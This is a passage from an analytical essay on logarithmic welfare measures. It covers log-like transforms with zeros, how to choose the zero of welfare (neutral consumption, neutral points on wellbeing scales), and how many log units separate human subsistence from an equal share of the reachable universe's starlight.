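Researchers who study job programmes or corruption often want to know by what percentage something changed. If every value is positive, the average difference in logarithms gives a rough answer. If some values are zero, researchers often use ln(1 + y) or another "log-like" function, which has a value at zero and behaves like a logarithm for large numbers. Chen and Roth (2022) prove in *Logs with zeros?* that if a programme changes the proportion of people at zero, its estimated average effect can be any size above zero, depending on the unit of measurement.

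Suppose a programme raises one person's work from 5 hours a week to 10. On the scale ln(1 + y), the effect is 0.61 if y is in hours and 0.69 if it is in minutes. Smaller units would hardly change it further, because 10 hours is twice 5 hours in any unit. For a person who goes from 0 hours to 10, there is no such ratio, and the effect is 2.40 in hours, 6.40 in minutes, and larger still in smaller units. Once the nonzero values of y are large, multiplying every value by a factor a adds about ln a to the effect for each person who moves off zero and almost nothing for people who were already working. The average effect therefore changes by about ln a times the net proportion of people whom the programme moves off zero.

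This approximation works well for a South African trial in which job seekers received certified test results to show to employers. The original paper reported an effect of 0.201 on a log-like measure of weekly hours, which was interpreted as a 20% increase. Chen and Roth repeated the analysis and got 0.417 with yearly hours and 0.031 with hours measured in full-time jobs of 40 hours a week. Certification had raised the proportion of people with any work by 5.5 percentage points, so the approximation gives a change of 0.055 × ln 52, or 0.217, for the switch from weekly to yearly hours. The actual change was 0.216. Chen and Roth also replicated ten papers from the *American Economic Review* that used the same log-like function. In five of them, multiplying the outcome by 100, as when switching from dollars to cents, changed the estimate by more than its original size.

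No cleverer function would fix this. Chen and Roth show that when zeros are possible, no measure can average the effects on individuals, be independent of units, and be calculable without knowing how each person would have fared both with and without the programme. Their advice depends on what the researcher wants to know:

- For a percentage, compare the averages. People in the trial worked 9.84 hours a week with certification and 8.85 without it, a rise of 11%.
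- To learn whether people who would have worked anyway got more hours, estimate that effect separately. The trial's data only narrow it down to somewhere between −0.20 and 0.28 log units.
- To give more weight to gains for people who have little, state directly what the step up from zero is worth.

The last case is the closest to logarithmic welfare. Chen and Roth suggest measuring y in multiples of the smallest positive amount, then assigning ln y to positive amounts and a negative number, −s, to zero. Adding s to every value produces the formula that gives death its own value.

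They applied it to a study of bribes paid on shipments between South Africa and Mozambique, where a tariff cut had reduced bribery. When paying no bribe was valued the same as paying the smallest bribe (s = 0), the estimated drop was 2.49 log units. With s = 3, it was 3.86. The original study used ln(1 + y) with bribes in Mozambican currency and found a drop of 3.7, so this choice implicitly valued the step from no bribe to the smallest one at nearly 3 log units. With bribes in thousands of dollars, ln(1 + y) gave a drop of only 0.11.

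### Match the repair to the question

Chen and Roth's suggestion makes sense only if there is a gap between zero and the smallest positive amount. A firm, for example, can't have half an employee. Human survival has a similar gap, since a person who needs $120 a year to stay alive can't survive on $60.

Suppose a planner has $120 for two such people. On the shifted curve with c = $120, giving each person $60 produces 0.41 log units per person, or 0.81 in total, while giving one person all $120 produces 0.69. A planner who maximizes the total would therefore split the money, and both people would starve. The same happens with the plain logarithm. If death is worth 0 and s is positive, the planner would save one of them.

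Millner considers it a drawback that cut-offs produce curves with points where calculus doesn't apply. This is inconvenient for modellers, but it isn't evidence about people. Millner also calls it "manifestly absurd" to let consumption fall to zero without accounting for the deaths, which is a good argument for the jump. When the population is fixed, accounting for the deaths means still counting the dead, with a welfare of 0.

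The subsistence level varies from person to person, and hunger raises the risk of death gradually. If q(x) is the chance of surviving on x, expected welfare is q(x) times the welfare of a survivor, and this product can be a smooth curve. Its shape near zero then depends on how many people die at each level of resources, which we can study but can't learn from an arbitrary c.

Subtracting m works well for comparing households that are all safely above subsistence, especially when some have little left after paying for necessities. It makes almost no difference to large fortunes, and it can't be used for questions about survival.

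A shift is appropriate when people can survive on zero. For example, a family with no cash income may grow food worth $300 a year, and c = $300 then describes what it has. Similarly, if people keep their present $40,000 a year and x is only what they receive on top of it, c = $40,000 is correct. Policy C is different because the 0.01% is everything humans have.

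## Choose the zero of welfare

If being dead has a welfare of 0, a year of life at consumption x has a welfare of ln(x/x₀), where x₀ is neutral consumption. Nobody can observe x₀ directly, since it may lie below what a person can live on. Economists infer it from the risks people take, from gambles or trades people might accept, and from surveys about when life stops being worth living. Their estimates range from 38 cents to more than $12,000 a year.

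Death is also only one of several outcomes that could serve as the zero, and each gives a different meaning to "twice as good".

### What a ratio means from each zero

On a logarithmic scale, an income y is twice as good as an income x if ln(y/x₀) = 2 ln(x/x₀), which gives

y = x²/x₀.

With x₀ at $99, the income twice as good as $40,000 is about $16 million. With x₀ at $1,990, it is about $800,000.

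If the zero is death, such a ratio has a fairly concrete meaning. A year at $16 million is twice as good as a year at $40,000 if a person would give up two years of the poorer life for one year of the richer one. This relies on the common but disputable assumption that welfare adds up from year to year. Research on safety and medicine often uses this zero. In *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006), Murphy and Topel set the utility of death at zero to estimate what Americans gained by living longer in the twentieth century.

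Never existing is a different zero, because it applies to whole lives. *Equivalent income versus equivalent lifetime* (Onder, Pestieau and Ponthiere, 2018) defines a critical income at which a person is indifferent between living on and dying, and compares it to John Broome's level of welfare that is neutral for continuing to exist. Whether a life is worth starting is a separate question, because death cuts off plans and attachments that a person already has, and someone who never exists has none. With a fixed population, no policy leaves anyone unborn, so the zero of never existing matters mainly when people use a number from population ethics.

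*Better Futures* sets the zero at human extinction, and its ratios describe gambles with humanity's whole future. The value of extinction need not equal the sum of the values of everyone's deaths.

If bare subsistence is the zero, "twice as good" means twice as far above the poorest life that a person can survive. With subsistence at $120 a year, an income of $13.3 million is twice as good as one of $40,000. Giving death a value of 0 as well brings back Weitzman's floor, where bare survival is no better than death. Murphy and Topel use "subsistence" differently, for the level of consumption at which utility is zero. This is neutral consumption, which need not be related to survival.

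Setting the zero at present affluence gives the strangest ratios. If $40,000 is the zero, $160,000 is twice as good as $80,000, and everyone below $40,000 has negative welfare. This zero is easy to adopt by accident. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), an economic study of how much extinction risk faster growth could justify, sets present US consumption at 1, so its logarithm is 0. The paper also adds a constant of about 6 to everyone's welfare, which keeps death at zero and puts the average American at 6. Copying the logarithm without the constant moves the zero from death to present US consumption.

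### What people pay to avoid small risks of death

Suppose a person with consumption c faces a small probability p of losing a year of life. Removing the risk adds p × ln(c/x₀) to expected welfare. Paying a small sum d reduces welfare by about d/c, because an extra dollar is worth 1/c log units to someone with c dollars. The person is indifferent when

d/c = p × ln(c/x₀).

The ratio d/p is the value of a life-year, the rate at which people exchange money for small chances of keeping a year of life. Rearranging gives

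value of a life-year / c = ln(c/x₀).

So the value of a life-year, counted in years of consumption, is the distance in log units between a person's consumption and neutral consumption. If v stands for that ratio, then

x₀ = c × e⁻ᵛ.

Jones values a statistical life in the United States at about $10 million for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years, or $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth 6.25 times annual consumption, which Jones rounds to 6. Neutral consumption is then $40,000 × e⁻⁶, or about $99 a year. The rounding matters, since a ratio of 6.25 would give $77.

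At a ratio of 6, an American with $40,000 would pay about $240 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a year. That is believable. But each extra unit in the ratio divides neutral consumption by 2.72:

| Value of a life-year, at $40,000 of consumption | Ratio | Neutral consumption per year |
|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | 3 | $1,990 |
| $200,000 | 5 | $270 |
| $240,000 | 6 | $99 |
| $400,000 | 10 | $2 |

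The value of a life-year slightly more than triples from the top of the table to the bottom, while neutral consumption falls by a factor of about 1,100.

The ratio also depends on what counts as consumption. Murphy and Topel include free time, which people enjoy only while they are alive. In one of their examples, a man who earns $45,000 a year at the peak of his career has a life-year worth more than $180,000. Dividing that value by his earnings gives a ratio of 4 and neutral consumption of about $820. But Murphy and Topel value his leisure at more than his earnings, so his goods and leisure together are worth at least $90,000, and the ratio is closer to 2. On a logarithmic curve, his welfare would reach zero if he had about 14% of his present goods and leisure combined. That 14% can't be compared with a poor person's cash income alone, because a poor person has leisure too.

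A deeper problem is that the calculation extrapolates far below the consumption levels at which people's choices were observed. Americans who accept higher pay for dangerous work provide evidence about welfare at consumption near $40,000. The $99 figure is valid only if welfare remains logarithmic down to one four-hundredth of that. Jones also considers a curve that bends more sharply, 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of the present US average. This curve fits the same choices, since it also makes a life-year now worth six times consumption, but welfare reaches zero at one seventh of present consumption, or about $5,700.

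A gentler curve has the opposite effect. In *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality* (2003; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2005), Becker, Philipson and Soares valued the gains in life expectancy in 49 countries between 1965 and 1995. In the 2003 version, they estimated that a person with an annual income of $241 would be indifferent between being alive and being dead. The lowest average income in their international data was $276, in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 1997.

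The $241 looks like rough support for the $99, but the agreement is mostly luck. Becker and colleagues started from an American income of $18,000 and a life-year worth only 2.9 times that. With a logarithm, those inputs would put neutral consumption at about $1,000. They got the lower figure because their curve bends slightly less than the logarithm:

welfare = 5c^0.2 − 14.97.

If a life-year were worth six times income on a curve of this shape, the constant at the end would have to be positive. A person who consumed nothing would then have a life worth living, so no level of consumption would be neutral.

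### Poor people's years

Any estimate of neutral consumption, x₀, implies a value for the lives of people who consume close to that amount. If x₀ is $99, a year at $500 is worth 1.6 log units and a year at $40,000 is worth 6. A planner who maximized total welfare would sacrifice three years of the poorer person's life to save one year of the richer person's. If x₀ is $1,990, the year at $500 is worth −1.4, and the planner would regard the poorer person's death as an improvement. People who live on $500 a year generally try hard to stay alive, which is a good reason to doubt the higher estimate of x₀.

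Jones and Klenow (2010) ran into this problem in *Beyond GDP?*, which compared living standards across countries by adding a constant to the logarithm of consumption. They asked what fraction of American consumption would make a random American life as good as a random life elsewhere. In the poorest countries, living for 50 years instead of 80 made surprisingly little difference to the answer because the formula gave each lost year so little value. They thought this seemed extreme. If they instead asked how much a poor country's consumption would have to rise to match American welfare, they valued the lost years at the American rate, and the same shortfall in lifespan made a very large difference.

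A calculation for Syria gave a similar result. War had cut average income there from $2,806 in 2010 to $1,215 in 2016, and life expectancy from 74.4 years to 69.5. In *The Domestic Welfare Loss of Syrian Civil War*, Onder, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2017) estimated that a Syrian would give up only $75 to $144 a year of the remaining income to regain the pre-war chances of survival. Wartime income was getting close to the neutral level, at which extra years have no value. Their curve puts that level at $425 for the $75 estimate and $124 for the $144 estimate. They found the result puzzling and tried several modifications, but none fully removed it.

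Willingness to pay is a poor guide to worth in such cases. A Syrian with $1,215 has little to pay with and badly needs every dollar. The logarithm already corrects for this need by measuring sacrifices in log units, but it still gives poor people's years less value. Someone who thinks a year of life matters equally for rich and poor has to reject either this zero or the idea that consumption determines the value of a year.

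### Choices between lotteries

A gamble that includes both death and extreme poverty tests neutral consumption more directly. Suppose that subsistence is $120 a year, and let s again be the welfare of a person who has just that much. The person can keep the $120 for certain or toss a coin between death and an income of nearly $38,000. The higher income is 2.5 tenfold steps above subsistence, so in base-10 logarithms its welfare is s + 2.5. If the person is indifferent,

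s = ½ × 0 + ½ × (s + 2.5),

and s is 2.5. A person who would accept a five-in-six risk of death for the same prize has

s = ⅙ × (s + 2.5),

and s is 0.5. To turn these into neutral consumption, divide $120 by 10ˢ. The first person's neutral consumption is 38 cents a year and the second person's is $38.

Both amounts are too small to live on, and the lower one belongs to the person who is less willing to risk life at $120.

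We can check the lotteries and the risk payments against each other. If the person who is indifferent to the coin toss had $40,000 a year, a life-year would be worth 11.6 times consumption, or $463,000. For the person who accepts a five-in-six risk of death, the ratio is 7.0 and the life-year is worth $278,000, which is close to the American figure that Jones uses. So evidence from American jobs, combined with the logarithm, seems to imply that very poor people would be surprisingly willing to risk death for a higher income. If x₀ is $99, a person on $120 should accept a 96% risk of death for a 4% chance of $40,000 a year.

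Few people would expect a poor person to take that bet. If they are right, life at $120 is better than the risk payments suggest, and either neutral consumption is well below $99 or the curve has the wrong shape. But intuitions about the lottery come mostly from people who have never lived on $120 a year. These intuitions may also reflect a dislike of gambling with one's life, regardless of how good that life is.

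### Years of life against poverty

In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2026) asked about a choice that involved no gamble. They surveyed nearly 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents imagined having a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. A drug would give them a stated number of extra years, from 1 to 40, but if they took it, they would live the rest of their lives on half their household income or below their country's poverty line.

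Someone with 10 years left who accepts the drug for another 10 prefers 20 poor years to 10 years at their present income. If they value future years as much as present ones, poverty takes away less than half of a year's welfare for them. By varying the numbers, Decerf and colleagues estimated how much of a year's welfare people think they would lose by becoming poor. Their main estimate is 75%, with a plausible range from 50% to just under 100%. At 75%, losing a year of life is as bad as spending 1.33 years in poverty.

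On a logarithmic scale, the fraction lost is

ln(x/y) / ln(x/x₀),

where x is the income before the fall and y the income after it. The poverty line in the survey was $16,800 per person in the United States. A fall from $40,000 to $16,800 costs 0.87 log units. If that is 75% of the welfare of a year, the whole is only 1.16 log units, and neutral consumption is about $12,600. If it is 50%, neutral consumption is about $7,100. With x₀ at $99, by contrast, the fall takes away only 14% of a year's welfare, and a person should accept nearly seven years of poverty to gain one year of life.

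The two methods' estimates of neutral consumption therefore differ by a factor of more than 100. Part of the gap may come from the scenario, in which the drug impoverishes the respondent's whole household. A parent might refuse it for the children's sake while still thinking that a poor life is well worth living. Respondents may also have imagined the pain of losing what they have, which people who were always poor don't feel. Finally, the logarithm may again have the wrong shape. When Decerf and colleagues tried to derive the fraction lost to poverty from the value of a statistical life, plausible assumptions about the curve gave values from 4% to 94%.

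A universal neutral consumption of $12,600 is not credible, because average income in Nigeria was $1,250 in 2024 and the study used a poverty line of $950 there. The main result still held across the seven countries. People seem to judge a poor life by the standards of the place where they live, so there may be no single dollar figure for neutral consumption.

### Asking people where zero is

Some researchers avoid incomes and ask people to place the zero of welfare on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 10. This neutral point is the score at which a year of life adds no welfare. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group, uses such scales to compare charities that save lives with charities that improve them. Its unit is the WELLBY, one point on the scale for one person for one year.

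In a summary for the institute, Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collected eight results from five sources:

| What people had to judge | Neutral point | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| The point at which life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70, Ghana and Kenya |
| When life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79, UK |
| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 2.00 | 75, UK |
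| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 2.49 | 35, probably UK |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 5.30 | 128, UK |
| The minimum acceptable level for living an extra year | 6.05 | 101, probably UK |

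The average is 2.82, or 2.58 with larger samples given more weight. Neither average deserves much trust. The estimates of the neutral point from all six questions about death, non-existence or whether life is worth living are between 0.56 and 2.54, and those from the other two questions are above 5, so 2.82 falls in a gap that contains no estimates. The two questions about policies supply 88% of the weight in the weighted average, and both come from one survey that is not yet published.

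That survey also tested two zeros on samples of the same size from the same countries. Questions about saving people from death gave 2.39, and questions about saving them from non-existence gave 2.54. On this evidence, the choice between those two zeros matters much less than whether a question mentions life and death.

The choice of neutral point can change a decision. In an example from Dupret and Plant, saving a person who will live another 30 years at 7 out of 10 is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5, and 150 if it is 2. A charity that improves lives could therefore do more good than the charity that saves this person if the neutral point is 5, but less if it is 2.

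Dupret and Plant find no obviously correct neutral point. A neutral point of 5 matches the middle of the scale, where a person is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, but it implies that prolonging the lives of the many people who report less than 5 would harm them. A neutral point of 0 avoids this but implies that no life can be bad, not even one of constant agony, because nobody can report less than 0. Any number in between looks like a compromise that no theory supports.

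They suggest that the answer may depend on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing is happiness, the natural neutral point is where happiness and unhappiness balance. If it is people's own judgments of their lives, people may also decide for themselves where life stops being worth continuing. The two views could be compatible. People might put the neutral point for life satisfaction at 2 because they think someone that dissatisfied would, on average, be neither happy nor unhappy.

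Converting a neutral point into neutral consumption also requires knowing how much wellbeing rises with each log unit of income. Suppose, for illustration, that a person with $40,000 a year reports 7 out of 10 and that each log unit adds one point. A neutral point of 2 is then five log units lower, at $270 a year, and a neutral point of 5 is at $5,400. If each log unit adds only half a point, a neutral point of 2 is ten log units lower, at about $2. So even if we knew the right neutral score from a survey, neutral consumption would still be very uncertain.

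### When people disagree about the zero

The surveys report averages, but people may truly differ about when life is worth living. Economists often compare people with different incomes and lifespans by their equivalent income, which is the income that would make a life of standard length as good, in the person's own view, as their actual situation. Fleurbaey and Ponthiere (2019), in *Measuring Well-Being and Lives Worth Living*, point out a paradox in this measure.

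Suppose Maria lives on $5,000 a year and thinks life is worth living on anything above $1,000. Paul lives on $20,000 but thinks life is worth living only above $25,000. If both live for the standard length of time, their equivalent incomes are the same as their actual incomes, so Paul counts as four times as well off as Maria. Yet by their own standards, only Maria has a life worth living. The measure is supposed to respect people's own preferences, but it ignores a very important one, which is how much income they need for life to be worth living.

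The remedy is to subtract each person's own neutral income. Leaving aside differences in length of life, Maria then has $4,000 and Paul has −$5,000. Fleurbaey and Ponthiere prove that a measure must take this form, apart from a rescaling that keeps the order, if it meets three conditions:

- It respects each person's own ranking of income and length of life.
- When people share a neutral income and have the same income and lifespan, it follows a stated rule about whether those who care more about longevity are better or worse off.
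- If two people's preferences are identical except that one person's are shifted up by a fixed amount of income, and they live equally long, it treats them as equally well off when they are the same number of dollars above their own neutral incomes.

One can object that Paul merely has expensive tastes and shouldn't count as worse off than Maria just because he demands more. Fleurbaey and Ponthiere mention this objection and note that it, too, would require changing the measure. The objection is strongest when Paul wants help at Maria's expense, and weaker when we are asking whether Paul's life is going well for him.

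The remedy settles less about logarithmic welfare than it seems to. A person with $2,000 and a neutral income of $1,000 is $1,000 above the zero, and so is a person with $41,000 and a neutral income of $40,000. The measure ranks them equally if they live equally long and both lifespans match its standard. On a logarithmic scale, the first person is 0.69 log units above zero and the second is 0.02 above. The proof also allows any rescaling that keeps the order, so it doesn't determine how many times better off one person is than another. It ensures only that people who find their lives worth living rank above people who don't.

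Describing humanity's welfare as a percentage of the best possible therefore involves an unstated choice about whose zero to use. One can apply the same neutral consumption level to everyone, which overrides the levels of people like Paul, or use each person's own and average the results. The second option needs a separate argument that one person's log unit is worth as much as another's.

### One death and everyone's death

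Jones uses the same zero for a person's death and for human extinction. A disaster that kills a random 10% of people and a 10% chance that everyone dies both give each person a 10% risk of death. If only each person's own welfare counts, the two are equally bad. Jones acknowledges that many people don't see them as equivalent.

They have good reasons. Extinction could happen without anyone dying early, if everybody lived a full life and nobody had children, and humanity may continue after everyone alive today has died. A person may care about both extinction and these deaths. Extinction also prevents future generations from existing and ends projects that people expect others to carry on. A smaller effect goes in the other direction. Dupret and Plant's formula for the value of saving a life includes the grief spared to others, and extinction would leave nobody to grieve.

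How much this matters depends on the extra weight given to extinction. With x₀ at $99 and death at zero, a life at $40,000 has 6 log units and a life at $16 million has 12, so the second is twice as good. Suppose someone considers extinction 6 log units worse than their own death. Measured from extinction, the two lives have 12 and 18 units, so the richer one is only 1.5 times as good. Moving x₀ from $99 to 25 cents would have the same effect on the ratio.

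Policy B raises both issues, since it would kill everyone and end the species. A reader who counts only the welfare of the people alive can leave policy B's value at 0. A reader who also wants humanity to continue can set the zero at extinction, but then has to state how many log units humanity's survival is worth. Otherwise, a high percentage for policy C may mostly reflect the value placed on that survival.

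## Count the log units from subsistence to the whole endowment

The zero of welfare fixes the bottom of the scale. To judge policy C, we also need to know how far above it the whole endowment and 0.01% of the endowment each lie. Dollars are little help, because galaxies have no market price. Energy works better, because we can express a person's food, a country's fuel and a star's light in watts, or joules per second.

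The expansion of space sets the physical limit on the endowment. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that because this expansion is accelerating, nothing that leaves Earth today can ever reach galaxies now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can see, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

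Suppose there are 10²¹ stars, each as bright as the Sun, which gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ W. Ten billion people would then have two galaxies each, or 10¹¹ stars per person that together give off 4 × 10³⁷ W.

| Resources per person | Watts | Factors of ten above the row before | Log units above the row before | Log units above subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The body's food energy (subsistence) | 10² | – | – | 0 |
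| Present affluence | 10⁴ | 2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| An equal split of the Sun's output | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 12.6 | 29.0 | 33.6 |
| 0.01% of the reachable stars | 4 × 10³³ | 17 | 39.1 | 72.8 |
| All the reachable stars | 4 × 10³⁷ | 4 | 9.2 | 82.0 |

Going from present affluence to an equal split of the Sun, for example, multiplies resources by 4 × 10¹². That is 12.6 factors of ten, each worth 2.30 log units, for a total of about 29. There are about 5 log units from subsistence to present affluence, 68 from there to the 0.01% share, and 9.2 from that share to the whole endowment.

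Someone with the 0.01% share has ten million stars. Even an equal split of the Sun's output would give each person a fifth of the sunlight that now falls on Earth, which Ord puts at 2 × 10¹⁷ W.

### The two lowest rows

The 100 W subsistence figure is close to the food energy a person needs. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization defines the minimum requirement as the energy that keeps a person with low physical activity at the lowest acceptable weight for their height (quoted in Our World in Data's *Minimum dietary energy requirement*, 2026). The map scale in Our World in Data's *Minimum daily requirement of calories, 2021* runs from 1,500 to 2,100 kcal a day, or 73 to 102 W. Using 73 W instead of 100 W would add only 0.3 log units to the total.

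The 10 kW for present affluence is an American level. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *How much energy does a person use in a year?* (2024), Americans used about 279 million British thermal units (Btu) of primary energy per person in 2023, or 9.3 kW. Primary energy is the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion to electricity or motion. *The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption* (2026), from the same agency, puts the national total for 2025 at 96 quadrillion Btu, or about 9.4 kW for each of some 340 million people.

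Enerdata, an energy data company, gives a slightly lower figure for 2025, equivalent to 8.6 kW. It also reports that Americans use over 70% more than the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so a typical person in a rich country uses about 5 kW. Using 5 kW for present affluence would move 0.7 log units from the first step to the next, leaving the total at 82. The world average was about 2.5 kW in 2022, or 3.2 log units above subsistence.

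### Dollars and watts

The first step is longer in dollars than in energy. With subsistence at $120 a year, the illustrative figure used earlier, a rise to $40,000 adds 5.8 log units instead of 4.6, because the affluent person spends 333 times as much as someone at subsistence but uses only 100 times as much energy.

One reason is that affluent people spend much of their money on things that need little energy per dollar, such as medical care, schooling and software, while a person on $120 a year spends nearly everything on food. The energy figures also cover different things, since the 100 W is all food and the 10 kW is all fuel and electricity. Adding food to the 10 kW barely changes the step, but if the poor person also burns 200 W of firewood, the step shrinks to 3.5 log units.

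Energy use is also a poor guide to how well people live. In 2022, the average Alaskan used almost six times as much primary energy as the average Rhode Islander. That would put Alaskans 1.75 log units higher on the table, but few people would conclude that they are that much better off.

The dollar figure also has a weakness, because $120 is only an assumed minimum. A 2026 United Nations report on food security, summarized by IISD (the International Institute for Sustainable Development), puts the average cost of a healthy diet in 2025 at $4.28 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. That is about $1,560 a year, only 3.2 log units below $40,000. But a healthy diet costs more than bare survival, so $1,560 is too high for subsistence.

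These differences are small compared with the 82 log units in the table. They would matter more if spending kept rising faster than energy use. In the first step, each log unit of energy goes with 1.26 log units of spending. There is little reason to expect this pattern from today's economy to hold for people who own galaxies, but if it did, the total would be 103 log units instead of 82. Every step would be longer by the same factor, so their relative sizes would stay the same.

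### What could change the count

Each row below changes one assumption behind the 4 × 10³⁷ W.

| Change | Effect on resources per person | Log units |
|---|---|---|
| Use the stars' estimated light instead of the Sun's | divide by 10 | −2.3 |
| Travel at 10% of the speed of light | divide by 1,000 | −6.9 |
| Set out a billion years late | lose 20% | −0.2 |
| Lose 99% of the galaxies to other civilizations | divide by 100 | −4.6 |
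| Keep only the Milky Way | divide by 10¹⁰ | −23.0 |
| Feed usable matter to black holes | multiply by about 100 | +4.7 |
| Compute in 500 billion years' time | multiply by 10¹² | +27.6 |
| Compute at the lowest possible temperature | multiply by about 3 × 10³⁰ | +70 |

The average star is dimmer than the Sun because it has half the mass, and a star's brightness falls much faster than its mass. Ord estimates that the whole affectable universe gives off 4 × 10⁴⁶ W of light, or 4 × 10³⁶ W per person, which is a tenth of the figure in the first table. This reduces the distance from present affluence to the 0.01% share from 68 log units to 66.

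A higher star count wouldn't necessarily make people richer. If there are 10²³ stars and Ord's estimate of their total light is right, the average star is a thousandth as bright as the Sun. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn give a range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars, which is 10 to 1,000 times lower than Ord's minimum. Using their range would take 2.3 to 6.9 log units off the total.

Spacecraft travelling at a constant fraction of the speed of light can reach that fraction of the distance light could. Volume scales with the cube of distance, so at 10% of the speed of light they could reach only a thousandth of the matter.

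In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) designed small self-copying probes and calculated how many galaxies the probes could reach. At 99% of the speed of light, they could reach 4.13 billion galaxies, compared with 762 million at 80% and 116 million at 50%. Cutting the launch speed from 99% to 50% therefore reduces the number of reachable galaxies by a factor of 36, or 3.6 log units.

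Ord's cube rule would give a factor of only about 8 for the same change. The factors differ because Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, so the expansion of space gradually slows them down, while Ord's rule is for spacecraft that keep their speed up, for example by stopping along the way and accelerating again. Armstrong and Sandberg also assume less than half as many galaxies per unit volume as Ord does, which explains part of the gap between their 4.13 billion and Ord's 20 billion.

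The energy needed for the launches hardly matters. For a payload of 30 grams, Armstrong and Sandberg's most energy-intensive option would take about six hours of the Sun's output.

Delay matters little at first. Ord estimates that waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies and waiting ten billion years about 80%, or 1.6 log units. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain within reach. If those galaxies were of average size, the loss would be nearly 20 log units.

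**Other civilizations.** Ord's totals are upper limits that assume no other intelligent life. If other civilizations had already taken 99% of the reachable galaxies, each person would lose 4.6 log units. If they confined humanity to the Milky Way, each person would lose 23 log units but still have 4 × 10²⁷ W, which is 59 log units above subsistence.

We see no sign of other civilizations, which is some evidence that none are close. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than two and a half million galaxies. The evidence against more distant civilizations is weaker because, as Ord points out, one expanding towards us at half the speed of light would be invisible until it had come halfway.

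Watts measure the rate of energy use, not total energy, and nobody could have the full 4 × 10³⁷ W soon. Even at the speed of light, it would take 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies and 60 billion to reach 90%. By then, many of today's stars will have burnt out, although new ones will still be forming.

Dividing up the total energy instead requires an assumption about how long people live, because the same stock can supply ten times the power for a tenth of the time. Ord puts the energy of the affectable universe, including the energy in matter, at about 10⁷⁰ J. Someone who used an equal share of it over 80 years would be 112 log units above subsistence. But that person would die long before a spacecraft reached another galaxy, and 69% of the energy is dark energy, which nobody knows how to use.

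Ord notes, however, that stars will radiate less than 0.001% of the universe's total mass as light. Matter that spirals into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as energy. About 98% of matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and may be unusable. Feeding the other 2% to black holes would release at least 100 times as much energy as all the starlight, if we could build the equipment.

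**A colder universe.** The largest possible increase is for people who want computation, for instance to run simulated worlds. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature. The universe's background radiation is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and cools as space expands. In 500 billion years it will be a trillionth as warm, so the same energy could erase a trillion times as many bits. After about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature will stop falling at around 10⁻³⁰ degrees.

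Reaching that floor would raise the total from 82 to about 152 log units. Ord treats such gains as an upper limit because reliable hardware for those temperatures may be impossible, and Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel question the whole strategy in a 2019 comment. A human body would also still need 100 W from food in a colder universe, so the gain is available only to a person whose welfare depends on computation and who is willing to wait.

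Ord's distances also assume that dark energy stays constant. If it changed enough for the universe's expansion to stop accelerating, the number of galaxies within reach would have no fixed limit. Ord suspects that the usable resources would still be finite, since most matter may decay before anyone reaches it and other civilizations would claim some of the rest.

### Why large errors make small differences

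If an estimate of the endowment is wrong by a factor of 1,000, its logarithm is off by ln 1,000, or 6.9, so the total becomes 75 or 89 instead of 82. The same error would make an estimate of how many people the universe could feed wrong by a factor of 1,000.

Overstating subsistence by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the range by 6.9 log units, just as understating the endowment by the same factor would. The estimates of neutral consumption, from 38 cents to more than $12,000 a year, are more than 10 log units apart. A disagreement about very poor lives can therefore affect a welfare calculation more than whether spacecraft travel at 10% of the speed of light or close to the full speed.

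### Compare one person with one person

Probably the most common mistake is to compare the whole species' resources with one person's needs. The 10²¹ stars together give 4 × 10⁴⁷ W, if we assume for simplicity that they are all like the Sun. That is 45.6 factors of ten, or 105 log units, above the 100 W that one person needs. But ten billion people have to share the stars, which takes away ten factors of ten, or 23 log units, so the correct figure is 82 log units.

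This mistake is easy to make because astronomers estimate totals, while economists usually describe the income of a person or household. It also puts humanity's 0.01% share 91 log units above one person's present affluence, instead of 68. The share is still 9.2 log units below the whole, so that loss looks smaller than it should relative to the inflated total.

Two totals can be compared directly, because dividing both by the same ten billion people doesn't change the difference in log units. Ord puts humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion W, and the estimated 4 × 10⁴⁶ W of starlight is 77 log units above that.

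The 105 log units would be correct for one person who owned every star. Everyone else would then have nothing.

### Unequal division

With E as the average endowment per person, let r be one person's resources as a multiple of that average. The person's welfare is ln(rE/x₀), and the average over everyone is

average welfare = ln(E/x₀) + average of ln r.

The last term is zero if everyone gets the same and negative otherwise, because a person who gets half the average loses more welfare than a person who gets one and a half times the average gains. The term doesn't contain E, so a given pattern of inequality lowers average welfare by the same number of log units whether people are dividing a village harvest or the reachable stars.

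| How ten billion people divide the total | Average loss compared with an equal split |
|---|---|
| The richest 1% take half | 0.64 |
| One person takes half | 0.69 |
| The richest 1% take 99% | 4.50 |
| One person takes 99.99% | 9.21 |

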